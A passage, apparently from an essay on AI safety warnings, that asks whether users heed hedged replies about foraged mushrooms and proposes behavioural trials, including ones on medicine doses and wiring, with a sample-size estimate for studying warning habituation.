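But the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. A reader can reconcile them by deciding that the system knows the species and its lawyers added the warning. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment similarly thought the system hedged because it was following rules. If the caution also made the system seem honest, the result would be worse than if it had named the species without a warning.

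Another reader may decide that the reply contradicts itself and go back to his own opinion. That may do no harm if he is an experienced forager dealing with a well-known species, but if he asked because he already thought the mushroom was edible, the reply has not made him any safer.

There are some reasons to expect people to follow the warning. "Do not eat it" is an instruction, while "looks edible" is only a description, and a cautious person will follow the instruction. People are probably even more likely to follow the warning if it comes first. These are guesses, and a company that uses such replies is relying on them.

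### Trials that measure action

The trial with French foragers and a pharmacist could test mixed replies safely. An app would randomly give each forager one of three replies about a doubtful mushroom: the name of an edible species with a standard disclaimer, the same name with "do not eat it", or "do not eat it" with no edible name. The researchers would count how many foragers kept the mushroom. They should also include plainly edible species, to measure how much good food each reply leads people to throw away.

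Researchers could test warnings about medicines by asking volunteers to prepare a dose from a box of dummy tablets labelled three times as strong as the instructions assume, then recording who stops or calls the pharmacist named in the AI's reply. For wiring, they could give people a kettle plugged into a socket that looks live but has no supply, and record who unplugs it before picking up a screwdriver. Researchers could then observe what people do rather than ask them to predict it, with no risk of a shock or an overdose.

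Habituation is harder to test because people need to see many warnings first. Suppose one wording cuts the share of people who keep a doubtful mushroom by ten percentage points, and researchers want to know whether weeks of needless warnings halve that effect. They would need four groups of about 2,400 people each, 16 times the total needed to detect the original effect. This is because the difference they are looking for is half as large, and they would be comparing two estimates that are each uncertain.

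A company with millions of users could run a trial comparing different wordings of a warning, provided it would be willing to give any of them to everyone. It could record whether people send a requested photograph of the mushroom's stem base or tap a poison centre's number. Neither action shows whether they ate the mushroom, so the company would also have to ask them the next day, when those who had fallen ill might be the least likely to answer.
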